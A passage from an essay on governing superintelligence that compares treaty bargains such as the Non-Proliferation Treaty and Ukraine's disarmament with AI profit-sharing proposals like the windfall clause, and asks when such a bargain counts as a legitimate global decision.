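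Checking compliance is difficult even under this treaty. Scientists have found a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amounts measured in the atmosphere. The parties responded by asking for more research and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, all parties agreed in Article IV to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations. A treaty on superintelligence could similarly offer tool AI to countries that gave up building anything more powerful. But civil technology can also help a country build what a treaty forbids. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had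 supplied. The chips that run a medical AI could also help to train a superintelligence.

Ukraine's disarmament shows that payment delivered during a handover is safer than a promise about later conduct. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the first stage, it would hand over at least 200 warheads within ten months while Russia supplied power-station fuel made from 100 tonnes of uranium. Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Ukraine received the fuel, but Russia broke its promise in 2014, when it seized Crimea.

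### Proposals to share AI's gains

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. Companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company that made profits equal to 3% of it and gave away a fifth of everything above 1% would pay $480 billion a year, or about $58 for each person on Earth.

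Companies risk little by making the promise because most will never earn that much, but one that does may want to change the terms, as OpenAI's history suggests. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% in the company instead.

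Other plans cover fewer people or offer less money. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed taxing large companies and private land to pay every American adult what he estimated could be $13,500 a year within a decade. People abroad would face the same risks but receive nothing. UN Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a voluntary fund of up to $3 billion to help developing countries use AI, which is less than 50 cents for each person in those countries. Neither plan calls for restraint or consent in return, so they would share AI's gains without settling the dispute over building superintelligence.

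### Whether a bargain is a verdict

A bargain can be a verdict if governments make it openly and it covers everyone able to build superintelligence. For example, they might sign a treaty that delays superintelligence for ten years and gives all members access to the best medical AI. Governments would then have chosen an option on a known date, by a recognised procedure, and the treaty would bind the developers. Access to the medical AI would help persuade countries to join and stay.

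Separate private deals could take the place of a verdict. A developer might pay one government after another until none objected, without anyone having decided the matter for the world. People who wanted a permanent ban would have lost without a vote, and governments might have kept the money rather than passing it on to their citizens.

Bargaining also favours people who have something to withhold. If two countries can build superintelligence without anyone's help, neither has to compensate a third country, however much it stands to lose. Poor countries without chips or advanced laboratories would have little to withhold. Future generations cannot refuse a deal, and neither can any digital minds that would exist only because of it.

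Ord accepts that a moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it. He thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part. A deal between the United States, China and a few companies would not meet that condition.
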